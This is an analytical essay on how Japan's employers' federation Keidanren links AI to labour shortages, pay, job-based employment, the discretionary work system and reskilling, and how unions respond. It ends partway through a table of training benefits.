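# Keidanren on AI, employment, reskilling and labour market reform

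## The annual labour report and Keidanren's argument about AI and labour shortages

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is Japan's largest employers' organisation. It had 1,580 company members in April 2026, most of them large, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026). It took its present form in 2002, when the original Keidanren merged with Nikkeiren, another federation. The original Keidanren was founded in 1946 to help rebuild the economy, and employers set up Nikkeiren in 1948 to deal with labour relations. Yoshinobu Tsutsui, an adviser to the insurer Nippon Life, has chaired Keidanren since 2025.

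Japanese companies and unions negotiate pay each spring in talks known as shunto. Most bargaining happens company by company, so Keidanren signs no national agreement and instead issues guidance in a report that its Committee on Management and Labor Policy publishes each January. Keidanren (2017) described this annual labour report as setting out the employers' basic stance towards the talks and its own policy on employment. Rengo, the Japanese Trade Union Confederation and the largest union federation, answers each edition in writing, and in 2025 and 2026 it did so the day after publication. Keidanren sells the full report as a book, so the open record of its contents consists of Keidanren's free summaries, its submissions to government and the unions' replies, which quote the report at length.

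These documents refer repeatedly to two types of employment. In membership-type employment, the traditional pattern, a company hires a person without a fixed job, moves them between posts and ties much of their pay to age and length of service. In job-based employment, a company writes a description for each post and sets pay accordingly. The difference affects how a company can respond when AI takes over a task. A membership-type employer can move the employee to another post, and may find it easiest to adjust by hiring fewer graduates the following spring.

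### From population decline to AI

Keidanren was basing arguments on Japan's shrinking population well before ChatGPT was released. In the 2017 edition of its annual labour report, it treated population decline as an opportunity to raise productivity and proposed reforming working practices, including breaks and leave. By 2020 its main target was seniority pay. Kwon reported in *Japanese Keidanren Calls for Abolishing Seniority System* that Keidanren wanted more job-based posts, and that its chair at the time, Hiroaki Nakanishi, feared the existing system could not stop talented people from leaving for jobs abroad.

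Pay became the report's leading topic from 2023, when Keidanren asked companies to look favourably on base-pay increases because prices were rising. It strengthened the request in each later edition. The 2025 edition included a formula, which Rengo (2025) largely endorsed, in which base pay rises to match both price increases of about 2% and productivity growth of about 1%. Rengo's reply addresses that edition heading by heading, from foreign workers to dismissal law, but does not discuss AI.

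According to Rengo (2026), the 2026 edition of Keidanren's annual labour report, published on 20 January 2026, stressed the use of digital technology and AI to cut costs, make operations more efficient and create higher value added. Rengo disputed much of the surrounding chapter but agreed with this part, and wanted employers and unions to work together to advance it.

AI was still a minor theme. In a statement to the government before the talks, Keidanren (2025) had named two keys to productivity, movement of workers between jobs and flexible work, especially wider use of the discretionary work system (a legal scheme that credits employees with an agreed number of hours, however many they actually work). AI appeared neither there nor in the one-page diagram of the 2026 edition that Keidanren gave the government in March, *Management's Basic Stance in the 2026 Spring Wage Talks* (2026). Keidanren's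 policy programme for fiscal 2026 lists AI under industrial strategy, with semiconductors and robots, and the items on labour reform do not mention it.

This changed in July 2026 with the closing document of Keidanren's yearly forum in Karuizawa. *Realising an Investment-Led Economy* (2026) puts AI first in its list of what business should do about labour reform. It says companies should adopt AI on the assumption that people and AI systems will work interactively, and should redefine roles and the meaning of work on that basis.

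The draft outline of the 2027 edition continues in this direction. Jiji Press' *Keidanren Want Wage Hikes to Take Root across Economy* (2026) reported on 2 September that Keidanren would probably urge employers to speed up reform of working practices "on the premise of using artificial intelligence", because shortages were becoming more acute. Under the draft, companies should redesign work on the assumption that they will use AI, which Keidanren had presented in January as one tool among several. The committee planned to begin substantive discussions after that story appeared, so the wording may change before publication in January 2027.

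### How the argument runs

Keidanren argues that Japan will have fewer workers but companies must still pay more. At a meeting with Rengo's leaders, reported by JILAF (2026), a Japanese labour foundation, Tsutsui attributed the need for higher pay to rising prices and an increasingly severe labour shortage. Keidanren wants productivity gains to fund the increases, and AI is one way to achieve them.

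Labour productivity is value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) divided by labour input, which statisticians count in workers or in hours:

labour productivity = value added ÷ labour input

If a company's 100 workers produce 1 billion yen of value added, its productivity is 10 million yen per worker. The company could use AI to produce the same amount with 90 workers, or to produce 1.11 billion yen with all 100. Either way, productivity rises 11%, to 11.1 million yen per worker. If wages take 60% of value added, average pay can rise from 6 million yen to nearly 6.7 million in both cases. But the first option removes ten jobs and leaves the total wage bill at 600 million yen, while the second keeps every job and raises the wage bill to 666 million.

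Keidanren describes AI as a way both to save labour and to raise output. Its March diagram puts "maximising value added" and "making labour input more efficient" side by side under productivity, and the draft for 2027 has the same pair. The uses of AI in the 2026 edition include cost cutting and efficiency, which mostly save labour, and higher value added, which raises output. Keidanren puts more emphasis on output. It complained in that edition that companies had put too much effort into cutting overtime and might have harmed value added as a result. Even under the heading of efficient labour input, it asked for more people to join the workforce, starting with better support for women returning to their careers.

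A company can cut ten posts without dismissing anyone. If ten employees retire and the company cannot find successors, AI fills a gap that would otherwise have reduced its output. Keidanren has this situation in mind, and its argument is persuasive there. The argument is much weaker when AI saves labour in one occupation and the shortage is in another. If an insurer needs fewer claims clerks, that helps a care home short of night staff only if the clerks retrain and accept the move.

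Keidanren comes closest to addressing this problem in the July document. It says digital technology will bring "quantitative and qualitative change" in labour, and that this change will fit badly with workers' existing skills, duties and pay. It proposes investing more in people, through wages and better conditions. A "quantitative" change could mean that companies need fewer workers, but Keidanren does not explain the term.

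A passage in the 2026 edition discusses the replacement of workers more directly, but it concerns past changes. Keidanren partly attributed the fall in labour's share of national income in advanced economies to technology replacing workers, and put the current share at around 60% in each of them. The Japan Council of Metalworkers' Unions (JCM) quoted and disputed this in its *Views on Keidanren's 2026 Report* (2026), arguing that the share has been flat or rising in the other countries since the late 2000s and that only Japan's has kept falling. Keidanren does not, in either passage, name an occupation that AI could eliminate or estimate how many jobs might be lost.

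The unions mainly dispute the claim that higher productivity leads to higher pay. Rengo pointed out that real productivity per hour rose 3% in the four years from fiscal 2021 while real wages fell 4%. JCM added that Japan's real productivity growth between 2019 and 2024 was the second fastest in the G7, after the United States. By these figures, recent productivity gains did not raise real wages, and gains from AI seem unlikely to do so unless bargaining changes. Keidanren has moved somewhat towards the unions' position, since it now treats base-pay increases as the standard for the wage talks.

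Rengo also reverses the causation, arguing that low pay is one reason why Japan ranks 29th of 38 OECD countries in productivity per worker, because wages are part of value added. That holds only if companies raise prices along with wages. Otherwise higher pay comes out of profits and value added does not change. Both organisations want large companies to accept higher prices from their suppliers.

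### How large the shortage might be

Keidanren collected its evidence on shortages in the data annex of its *Action Plan for Actively Promoting Labour Mobility* (November 2025). The annex also shows that the labour force grew from 66.09 million in 2014 to 69.57 million in 2024, which complicates the argument. Unemployment fell from 3.6% to 2.5% over the same period. The population shrank, so the labour force grew because a larger share of people worked.

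The decline is therefore a projection. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, a government research body, worked out three scenarios in 2024, starting from 69.02 million people in 2022:

- With strong growth and rising participation, the labour force is 67.91 million in 2040, a fall of 1.6%.
- With baseline growth and a gradual rise in participation, it is 65.36 million, a fall of 5.3%.
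- With no growth per head and participation as it is now, it is 60.02 million, a fall of 13%.

The gap between the best and worst cases is nearly eight million people and depends on economic growth and on how many women and older people work. In the worst case, each worker would have to produce 15% more in 2040 than in 2022 to keep total output constant, or about 0.8% more each year. In the middle case, the required increase would be about 0.3% a year. Keidanren's target of roughly 1% would cover either case if hours per worker stayed the same. For the economy as a whole, fairly ordinary productivity growth could therefore offset the loss of workers, even without a dramatic contribution from AI.

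The annex also includes projections for 2035 by Persol Research and Consulting and Chuo University of the gap between labour demand and supply in each industry. The gaps add up to about 17.7 million hours a day, or 2.2 million eight-hour shifts. The table below compares these gaps with the use of generative AI, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Panel Presents Draft Vision of "AX" in 2030* (2026) reported in November from Cabinet Office material.

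| Industry | Projected shortfall in 2035, million hours a day | Shortfall as share of labour demand | Generative AI use, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services | 5.32 | 7.3% | no figure |
| Wholesale and retail | 3.54 | 6.8% | no figure |
| Medical care and welfare | 2.26 | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| Construction | 2.03 | 8.8% | 17.7% |
| Manufacturing | 1.60 | 3.2% | 30.5% |
| Transport and post | 1.08 | 6.3% | 12.4% |
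| Information and communications | 0.58 | 3.5% | 46.8% |
| Education | 0.43 | 2.2% | 20.6% |
| Public service | 0.40 | 3.0% | 25.6% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 0.36 | 2.2% | 38.5% (finance) |
| Agriculture, fisheries and mining | 0.12 | 1.8% | no figure |
| Electricity, gas and water | 0.02 | 1.5% | 32.3% (energy) |

Figures for both projected labour shortages and generative AI use are available for nine industries, although the categories do not match exactly. Of these, construction, transport and medical care have the largest shortfalls relative to demand and use generative AI the least. Companies are adopting the technology fastest in industries where the projected shortage is relatively mild.

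The table measures use broadly. Its figures come from an online survey of 96,156 workers and count anyone whose workplace had introduced generative AI in some form, including trials and voluntary use. The survey is more than a year old, so the levels are probably out of date. In the communications ministry's *Progress in the Use of AI by Companies*, the share of respondents whose firms had a policy of using generative AI rose from 49.7% to 68.9% in one year. I expect the ranking of industries to last longer because it reflects the kind of work each industry does, though the survey cannot confirm this.

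Low use of AI could also mean that the gains are still to come. The Cabinet Office material gives the example of AI drafting nursing records and referral letters, which would save hospital staff some time. But much of the work short of staff in care, construction and haulage is physical, and AI that produces text can reduce only the related paperwork.

### Physical AI

Tsutsui proposes robots as an answer to this difficulty. Jiji Press' *Keidanren Vows to Lead Efforts to Bolster Domestic Supply Chains* (2026) reports that, at a press conference closing the July forum, he described physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots, as "a candidate to break down the obstacle of labor supply constraints". This fits the shortage figures better than anything else Keidanren has put forward on AI and work, because it concerns the tasks that a chatbot cannot do.

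"Candidate" is a fair word because the forum document does not estimate how many hours such robots could supply, in which industries or by when. It lists physical AI under industrial competitiveness, as a field in which Japan might win, so Keidanren sees it as a product to sell as well as a substitute for missing workers.

Physical AI also saves a lot of labour. The projected shortfall of construction workers is 8.8% of demand. Robots that saved that share of building work would close the gap, and robots that saved twice as much would leave a surplus of builders unless the industry built more. Keidanren's argument that AI fills empty posts holds until the shortage is closed, and Keidanren has said little about what should happen after that.

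### What AI has done to work and hiring so far

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan* offers the most direct outside support for Keidanren. It concludes that AI could help relieve Japan's labour shortages but could not solve them alone. Among Japanese workers who use AI, more expect it to create jobs than to destroy them, and the benefits extend to small companies and rural areas.

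The same study gives reasons to expect less in the short run. Only 8.4% of workers said they used AI at work, and on average 35.8% of those users, or about 3% of all workers, said it had improved their performance or conditions. Older workers and non-regular employees (those on fixed-term, part-time or agency contracts) were less likely to use AI and less likely to gain from it. Keidanren is counting on older people to enlarge the workforce, and by its own figure fixed-term and similar workers make up about 40% of employees. The OECD also recommended vocational training for people who lose their jobs to AI, a group missing from Keidanren's account of the shortage.

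Company surveys produce higher numbers because a firm counts as a user even if few of its staff use AI. Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers use generative AI* (2026) reported a March survey of 10,312 businesses by the research firm Teikoku Databank. Overall, 34.5% used generative AI, but the share was 63.6% among companies with more than 1,000 employees and 29.6% among those with five or fewer. Keidanren's members are mainly large companies. Small and medium-sized firms employ about 70% of Japan's workers, as Keidanren noted in the 2026 edition, so adoption by its members alone would not reach most of the labour market.

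Graduate recruitment is the first place to look for signs that AI is already replacing workers at large companies, and the spring 2026 surveys show no general collapse in it. In Jiji Press' *20 Pct of Major Japan Firms to Increase Spring 2027 Recruits* (2026), 21 of 100 large companies planned to take on more graduates in 2027 and 21 planned to take on fewer. More than half expected recruitment to become difficult from 2028, which suggests they did not expect AI to make new staff unnecessary soon. A Yomiuri Shimbun survey of 111 companies found a similar balance, with 19% planning more and 18% fewer. HR Brew's *Just 19% of large companies in Japan plan to hire new graduates* linked the weaker hiring plans to digital transformation and a preference for mid-career recruits. Digital transformation may include AI, but it also covers many other changes, and a company that hires experienced workers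 instead of graduates has not necessarily cut jobs. The totals alone cannot separate these causes.

In *The Changing Reality and Outlook of New Graduate Recruitment*, Daiwa Institute of Research economists Takasu and Tamura (2026) still described a market that favours students, about 70% of whom held informal offers before recruitment officially began on 1 June. They attributed this to structural labour shortages but noted that the spread of AI had raised new concerns.

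Figures for regular staff are just as mixed. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare asks employers whether they are adding or cutting regular staff, then subtracts the share cutting from the share adding. For January to March 2026, the balance was +14 points in information and communications and −5 in finance, the two industries that use generative AI most. Finance employers expected the balance to return to +3 in the following quarter. At this level of detail, the figures do not show AI pushing employment in the same direction in both industries.

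Better evidence may come from the government. The Cabinet Office and the labour ministry plan to survey companies and workers in the second half of fiscal 2026, estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, and analyse the effect on jobs and wages.

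## Job-based employment and working hours

Keidanren argues that Japanese companies tie pay too closely to age and hours worked. It promoted job-based employment to loosen the link with age, and wants to widen the discretionary work system to loosen the link with hours. It cites AI as a reason to change the law on working hours, but some researchers see AI as a reason to avoid job-based employment.

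### The campaign for job-based employment

In 2020, Keidanren called for more job-based posts, partly in response to a shortage of digital specialists. Companies that raise pay with length of service struggle to offer a young data engineer the market rate, whereas job-based employers can set a rate for the post. A written job description also makes a post easier to compare with those at other companies, which helps people who want to change employer.

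Keidanren came to advocate a "company-specific employment system", in which each company combines membership-type and job-based employment to suit its business. A manufacturer could, for instance, hire software engineers into defined posts and still recruit graduates to train and move between posts. This flexibility made the proposal easier to accept but harder to assess, since almost any reform of personnel policy could count as a company's own mixture.

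Rengo noted that the 2026 edition of Keidanren's annual labour report promotes job-based employment less strongly than editions up to 2023 did. The 2026 edition covers the subject in one topic box, which contains a general description, survey results and a reference to government guidelines from 2024.

Adoption of job-based employment has been slow. Keidanren's *2025 Top Management Survey on Personnel and Labour Affairs* (2026) drew usable answers from 339 companies, a little over a fifth of its members. Of these, 26.4% had introduced job-based employment, planned to, or were considering it. Three-quarters of that group, or about 20% of respondents, had already introduced it. The percentages imply that about 43 companies did so between 2020 and 2025, and about 18 before 2020. Companies interested in personnel reform may have been more likely to reply, in which case the share of adopters among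 all members is lower.

Companies that adopted job-based employment gave reasons similar to Keidanren's. In the survey, 71% of them wanted pay to reflect work, role and contribution, 63% wanted to attract and keep talented people, and 38% mentioned the growing importance of specialists. Among companies without job-based employment, half said it did not suit their work and 40% found duties hard to define. Only 1.3% cited difficulty in reaching agreement with unions.

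Most companies that have adopted job-based employment apply it mainly to managers. About 43% of adopters apply it to all managers and 23% to all employees. Even for job-based posts, 82% of adopters set a pay range, so two people in the same post can earn different amounts.

Critics doubt that what Japanese companies call job-based employment fits the term. Keidanren's survey defines it loosely, as close to specialist or professional employment, with companies assigning or transferring people who have the knowledge a job requires. Shiraishi and Iwai (2026), researchers at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, use a stricter definition in which the contract limits the employee's duties, location and hours. They describe much of what Japanese companies have introduced as membership-type employment in job-based style. Rengo similarly distinguishes a company's pay and personnel rules from the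 employment system of a whole society, and called the title of Keidanren's topic box, "The current state of job-based employment", inappropriate.

A company that has changed only its pay rules can still transfer an employee whose work AI takes over, just as a membership-type employer can. The criticism applies only partly to Keidanren, which prefers company-specific mixtures and never asked for the pure form of job-based employment. But a company that says it has "job-based employment" may mean the pure form or only a change in pay rules.

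### Skills instead of jobs

In *What the AI Era Needs Is "Skill-Based" Rather Than "Job-Based" Employment*, Shiraishi and Iwai argue that AI changes tasks too quickly for fixed job descriptions. Their main example is the call centre. In 2018, AI suggested answers to human operators and handled simple enquiries. In November 2025, SoftBank and its partner Gen-AX announced a system that could complete complex telephone conversations without human help. Operators are moving towards handling difficult calls, supervising the AI and managing its training data, so a job description written in 2018 would have been badly out of date by 2025.

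They propose that companies organise employment around skills. A company would work out which skills its strategy requires, record which of them its employees have, and use the difference to decide whom to hire, train and transfer. The table compares this with the two existing types.

| | Membership-type | Job-based | Skill-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties | Open-ended | Set out in the contract | Redesigned as needs change |
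| Hiring | For membership of the company | For a particular post | For missing skills, or for potential |
| Transfers | Mainly the company's decision | Limited by the contract | Matched to skills and the employee's wishes |
| Pay | Rises largely with seniority | Follows the post | Reflects contribution and the scarcity and level of skills |

Keidanren's data suggest that job descriptions may not keep pace with AI. Among companies adopting or considering job-based employment, 40.7% did not update job descriptions regularly or did not intend to, while 29.1% updated them about once a year or more often. Even these companies could fall behind, because AI capabilities now change considerably within a year.

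Skills may not solve the problem, because a company that neglects a few hundred job descriptions would have to keep records of every employee's skills, which also go out of date. Shiraishi and Iwai acknowledge that communication and other soft skills are hard to define and assess. They also blame part of Japan's mismatch between pay and results on the traditional ability-grade system, which ranks employees by their assessed ability to do work. Skill-based pay could cause the same mismatch unless assessments were much more specific and employers were willing to pay less for obsolete skills.

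Shiraishi and Iwai's evidence of success comes mostly from individual companies. They cite a 2020 case study of IBM by Qin and Kochan, in which employees who earned a learning badge had about a 9% higher chance of promotion, or 16% for more practical badges. Ambitious employees may both collect badges and win promotion, so the figures do not establish that the badges caused the promotions. Employees whose company marks down their skills need another employer who values them, and Shiraishi and Iwai warn that employers would gain bargaining power under their system if workers could not easily move.

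### How discretionary work operates

Under the discretionary work system, an employee with eight agreed hours a day earns eight hours' pay whether they work ten hours or six. The employer must largely let the employee decide how to do the work. According to Keidanren's *Calling for an Expansion of the Discretionary Work System* (May 2026), employers must still provide breaks, pay a premium for night and holiday work, and monitor actual hours to protect employees' health.

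The law has two versions of the discretionary work system. The specialist version, created in 1987, covers 20 listed kinds of work, including research, systems analysis, journalism and law, and requires a labour-management agreement. The planning version covers planning, research and analysis related to business operations, and a joint committee of management and employees must approve its use by a four-fifths majority (Iwai, 2025, *Discretionary Work in One Minute*). Both versions require the individual employee's consent, a rule extended to the specialist version in 2024. Employers may not penalise anyone who refuses.

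In its submission to a government subcommittee on 22 April 2026, Keidanren connects the system with AI, stating that work whose results are not proportional to time, such as work using generative AI, is increasing rapidly. People who use AI well can save time or add value, so their hours become a poorer measure of what they achieve. The May proposal is more cautious and says only that AI is likely to change working patterns and the quality of work substantially.

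Keidanren makes the general objection that overtime pay can leave a fast worker earning less than a slow one. If AI lets an employee write a report in six hours instead of ten, for example, they lose two hours of overtime pay under ordinary rules, which gives them a reason to work slowly. Under a discretionary arrangement with eight agreed hours, their pay stays the same and they can go home early.

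This holds only if the amount of work stays the same. If the manager responds to the faster report by asking for a second one, the employee may work ten hours for eight hours' pay. Keidanren replies by citing a 2019 labour ministry survey, in which about 64% of specialist workers and 60% of planning workers said they decided the amount and content of their own work. More than a third of each group did not say so, and the survey predates generative AI.

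Neither of Keidanren's documents measures how much AI has increased this kind of work. The closest figure in its company survey is the 73.7% of respondents that used digital technology or AI to keep working hours down. This suggests that AI saves time, but not that hourly pay has become unsuitable.

### What Keidanren wants to change

In its April submission, Keidanren proposed widening the scope of discretionary work only at companies with a majority union (one to which more than half the employees belong), and only with health safeguards. About 69% of the companies in its survey had such a union. The idea dates from January 2024, when Keidanren argued that management and unions know the work better than legislators and should be able to agree exceptions to the rules. The May proposal recalls the union condition but does not expressly attach it to the new kinds of work it lists:

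- Mixed work, in which someone mainly does eligible planning but also has other duties. At present even a small amount of ineligible work, such as maintaining a new computer system or sitting on a safety committee, rules out the whole arrangement.
- Developing and proposing products or services for a particular client. This would exclude sales offices that only sell.
- Planning and analysis at a shared-services company, which handles functions such as personnel for other companies in its group.

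The current planning category excludes the client and shared-services work because it concerns another company's business. A planner who helps maintain software one afternoon a week hardly seems to need different protection from one who only plans, so the case for allowing some mixed work is fairly strong. Deciding how much ineligible work to allow is harder. Keidanren says planning and similar tasks must make up most of the job for client work, but it gives no percentage for mixed work.

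Keidanren draws its proposed safeguards from companies that already use discretionary work. Some remove employees from the system when their hours pass a limit, arrange interviews with a doctor, or pay a monthly allowance based on average overtime before the change to discretionary work. Keidanren also suggests requiring some work experience. It resists making a minimum rest period between working days a condition because, it argues, discretionary workers sometimes produce their best results in concentrated bursts. Nearly 31% of companies in its survey already had a rest-period system, against 6.9% in the labour ministry's national survey, so the condition would be less new to its members than to other employers.

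Rengo opposes any widening of the system. It says telework and flextime already allow flexible work, and employers can base pay on something other than hours under existing law. Because the rules were tightened as recently as the 2024 reform, it wants the government to enforce them first. It also rejects Keidanren's request to let a committee approve the system for a whole company or region, because conditions differ between workplaces.

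Keidanren answers that flextime gives employees control over their hours but does not require employers to give them control over how they work, and that it keeps overtime pay. However, its members' replies give some support to Rengo's position on the law. Only 3.4% of companies without job-based employment cited labour law based on managing working time as a reason. When companies chose up to three subjects other than pay to emphasise in future talks with unions, only 2.1% chose discretionary work. This may be partly because companies and unions cannot agree to extend it beyond the legal list of eligible work, but the figure fits poorly with the annual labour report's description of the reform as a most urgent priority.

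### Demand, hours and pay

Keidanren's headline comparison is that 33% of white-collar workers want discretionary work while 1.4% have it. The 33% comes from a November 2025 survey that a private research company carried out for Keidanren among 1,083 regular white-collar employees aged 23 to 60 who were not already in the discretionary work system. The other 67% did not want to join. The 1.4% comes from a labour ministry survey of workers in general, many of whom do jobs that nobody proposes to add to the system. The gap therefore overstates unmet demand, although white-collar workers' wish for more choice is probably real.

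Keidanren's papers also give two figures for how many people value working at their own pace, and both appear in the April submission. Of workers already in the system, 67.4% named this as a benefit, while 79.3% of the 357 people outside it who wanted to join gave it as a reason.

Keidanren relies mainly on the labour ministry's 2019 survey and later analyses of it for evidence on the effects of the discretionary work system. In 2022 a ministry study group reported that, by regression analysis, discretionary work could not be said to lengthen hours markedly, which leaves room for a moderate increase. Keidanren also cites a secondary analysis by the University of Tokyo economist Daiji Kawaguchi, who controlled for age, education, family, length of service, rank and occupation. These analyses are meant to compare similar people, so they are better evidence than a simple average, but they cannot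 remove every difference between people who enter the system and people who do not.

In the raw 2019 figures, workers covered by the discretionary work system averaged 45 hours 18 minutes a week, compared with 43 hours 2 minutes for other workers, according to *The Debate on Discretionary Work Is Finally Nearing Its Essence after 20 Years* by Noishi (2026), a personnel consultant. Covered workers were also more likely to work late at night, but nearly equal shares of both groups, about 11%, said their health had worsened.

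Keidanren emphasises that covered workers earn about 13% more a year than comparable workers, but a footnote to the May proposal gives a rough estimate that their hourly pay is only about 1% higher. Most of the extra income therefore comes from working longer hours, which also weakens the claim that the system rewards results.

In 2019, about 80% of covered workers said they were satisfied or fairly satisfied. Rengo objects that satisfaction rose with income, so the answers may reflect workers' satisfaction with their pay. Keidanren cites a 2024 survey of 59 companies as evidence that consent is genuine, because 36% had seen at least one employee refuse or withdraw. But a single refusal at a large company is weak evidence, and the other 64% had never had one.

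On 30 November 2026, the labour ministry presented preliminary results of the first survey since the 2024 reform. Noishi reports that satisfaction was 90.5% in the specialist version and 85.3% in the planning version. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Discretionary Workers Average 9 Hours 8 Minutes a Day* (2026) reports that 36.5% of covered workers did not know how many hours their employer had agreed to count. The reported gap between agreed and actual hours depends heavily on who answers.

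| Survey and respondents | Agreed hours a day | Actual hours a day | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, workplaces | 8h 14m | 8h 44m | 30m |
| 2026, workplaces | 8h 11m | 8h 26m | 15m |
| 2026, workers, from Nihon Jiji Shimbun | 8h 13m | 9h 8m | 55m |
| 2026, workers who knew their agreed hours, from Noishi | 7h 46m | 9h 2m | 1h 16m |
| 2026, planning workers who knew their agreed hours, from Noishi | 6h 48m | 8h 58m | 2h 10m |

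The two accounts of workers' answers differ, possibly because they average over different groups. Even a gap of 55 minutes a day adds up to more than 18 hours over 20 working days. An allowance may cover some of that time, so it may not all be unpaid.

High satisfaction supports Keidanren's view that the system suits most people in it. But the consent rule may have raised satisfaction by letting unhappy employees leave it, which would support Rengo's case for enforcing the reform. The gap in hours is a problem for Keidanren either way, and it makes a limit on actual hours the most important of its proposed safeguards.

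### The subcommittee and the law

The government planned to widen discretionary work in its 2018 labour reform but dropped the measure after flaws emerged in the survey data behind it, as Noishi recounts. In April 2026 Prime Minister Takaichi asked officials to speed up a new review of the system, including which workers it should cover.

The task went first to the labour market reform subcommittee of the government's growth strategy council. The labour minister chaired the subcommittee, and its members included senior officials of Keidanren and Rengo. Its conclusions of 2 June 2026 record both positions and settle only part of the dispute. The subcommittee said the government should keep the existing caps on overtime. It called for a review of the scope of discretionary work, provided that measures against abuse protect health, prevent long hours and secure appropriate pay. It also asked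 for further work on rest periods, limits on consecutive working days and a right to disconnect outside working hours. It did not endorse Keidanren's three kinds of work or mention AI in its discussion of working-hours law.

The details passed to the Labour Policy Council, which advises the labour minister and includes employer and union representatives. The cabinet put the review into its growth strategy in July, and on 16 September the council's working conditions subcommittee agreed to meet two or three times a month, according to Akinai's *Working-Hours Law Review to Go to Two or Three Meetings a Month* (2026). Union groups outside Rengo, including Zenroren, demonstrated at the ministry that day against looser rules, as the Communist Party newspaper *Shimbun Akahata* reported.

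On 23 October the ministry set out the main choices, which Akinai's *Discretionary Work: Widen the Scope or Enforce the Rules?* (2026) lists as how to prevent abuse, and whether to add new kinds of work or concentrate on enforcing the 2024 reform. Noishi reports that one member at that meeting called for early expansion, arguing that AI was reducing the amount of work in which time and results correlate, especially in research and planning. The labour side replied that workplaces were already misusing the system and that the council should deal with that first. In early December 2026 the council was still discussing the matter, and the 2024 rules remained in force.

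## Reskilling and movement between jobs

Keidanren wants workers to move to jobs and companies where they can produce more, and to learn what the new work requires. Its action plan of 10 November 2025 sets out 23 requests, sorted by priority and date, on moves between companies, moves within them, and work with universities. Most of the requests come from earlier annual labour reports.

### How many people move

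According to the plan, the number of regular employees who wanted to change jobs rose from 3.07 million in 2013 to 5.61 million in 2024 (83%), while the number who did so rose from 0.98 million to 1.35 million (38%). Among non-regular workers, the number who wanted to move fell from 4.46 million to 3.86 million, and the number who moved hardly changed. The growth in people who want to move but have not is therefore among regular employees. Dividing movers by those who want to move does not give a success rate, because one person may want to leave for years and another may stop wanting to once they have moved.

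Average length of service in Japan was 12.4 years in 2024, the same as in 2019. It was 3.9 years in the United States, 9.4 in Britain and 10.1 in Germany. Japan's workforce is old, which probably explains part of the difference.

Keidanren also reproduces a 2022 survey by the recruitment company Recruit of people who looked for a new job but stayed where they were. A third said they had no time to search, 28% found too few offers with the pay or conditions they wanted, and 27% did not know which industry would suit them. Only 1.8% said retirement pay had kept them from leaving, although Keidanren gives reforming retirement benefits a fairly high priority. The survey may understate this obstacle, since people with a lot of retirement pay to lose may never start looking.

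Changing jobs has become more financially rewarding. In 2024, 40.5% of people who changed jobs earned more afterwards and 29.4% earned less. In 2010, slightly more people had earned less after changing jobs than had earned more.

### What companies and the state would do

Keidanren rates each item from one star to three. The table groups the items by who would have to act. It omits two items on universities, both rated two stars, which concern courses designed jointly with companies and better careers education.

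| Priority | Companies | Government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three stars | Year-round hiring, and more hiring of experienced and returning staff; diversity and flexible work; career advice and internal job postings | Unemployment benefits that reward early re-employment; simpler overtime rules for second jobs; wider social insurance; taxes that do not influence the choice of job; support for adult education |
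| Two stars | Company-specific employment systems; study leave, shorter hours and help with fees | Better matching at job centres; payments after invalid dismissals; retirement benefits that do not hinder moves; easier training benefits |
| One star | Second jobs, including inside the company; moves between types of contract; use of study records in hiring and transfers | Guidelines on ending contracts; tax relief for training and for hiring people with doctorates |

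Most of the work runs from fiscal 2026 to 2028. To influence companies, Keidanren plans to describe the measures in its annual labour report, publish examples in its handbook for the wage talks and survey its members each year. To influence the government, it plans to negotiate with labour ministry officials and argue its case in the Labour Policy Council. Keidanren sets no target for how much its members should spend on training or how many people should change jobs.

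The share of companies that recruit experienced workers has already risen, from 59.9% in fiscal 2013 to 83.3% in fiscal 2024, according to the plan's annex. Companies have done less on training. *60% of Companies Do Not Support Reskilling* (Noishi, 2026), which summarises the labour ministry's 2026 white paper, reports that investment in human capital in 2021 was 58% of its 1995 level, while companies' ordinary profits had more than tripled. Companies could have used those profits to pay for much more training themselves, which weakens the case for asking the state to pay first.

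Only one of the plan's requests mentions AI. Keidanren wants Hello Work, the public employment service, to make fuller use of generative AI and other digital technology to match people with jobs. In 2024, 13.2% of people starting new jobs found them through Hello Work's offices, down from 20.8% in 2012, so even much better matching there would affect only a minority of job moves.

### Short courses and study records

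Keidanren's three-star request on adult education centres on micro-credentials. A university or private provider awards these to certify what a student has learned in a unit of study smaller than a degree. An office worker could, for example, take a short certified course in data analysis without enrolling for a master's degree. Keidanren also wants people to have a lifelong record of these credentials that they can show to employers.

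A certificate helps someone change jobs only if employers value it. Yet Keidanren gives one star to companies' use of micro-credentials in hiring and transfers, and three to the government's work in promoting them. Its survey suggests that companies are not very interested in certificates. It asked companies what matters when they work with a university, and 61 answered. Of these, 87% chose courses that motivate employees, 75% chose content directly related to work, and only 23% chose courses that lead to a qualification.

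Keidanren presented that survey to a government subcommittee on 26 February 2026. Of the 109 companies surveyed, 63.3% gave employees support or incentives to study, such as help with fees, access to online courses or time off. About 65% used private training providers and 37% used Japanese universities. About 57% wanted to use universities more, though nearly all of these said they would "if there is an opportunity".

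Companies most wanted university courses in AI and digital skills. Depending on the level of degree, 80% to 87% of companies interested in technical courses wanted specialists in fields such as AI, data science and systems development. Basic knowledge of AI and digital technology was also the most popular subject for general staff training. But 57% of companies that answered the question had not told universities what they wanted, a problem Keidanren could fix without public money. Some had not done so because they did not know whom to contact.

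The survey was about cooperation with universities, and companies already interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. Noishi reports a larger survey of 5,103 companies, which the personnel website Nihon no Jinjibu conducted in March 2026. Only 39.9% supported reskilling, and 7.6% did so actively. The share supporting reskilling was 47.9% among companies doing better than their market and 27.9% among those doing worse. Successful companies can better afford training, so this difference does not show that training made them successful.

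### How training benefits work

Japan pays training benefits from employment insurance, to which employers and workers contribute. The worker chooses an approved course, pays for it and claims back part of the fee. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Labour Ministry Launches National Campaign for Relearning* (2026) gives the rates, and Keidanren's submission gives examples of courses.

| Benefit | Examples | Share of fees | Maximum |
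| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | English tests, bookkeeping, office software | 20% | 100,000 yen |
| Specific general | Introductory care training, lorry licences | 40%, or 50% after gaining a qualification, for example | 200,000 or 250,000 yen |
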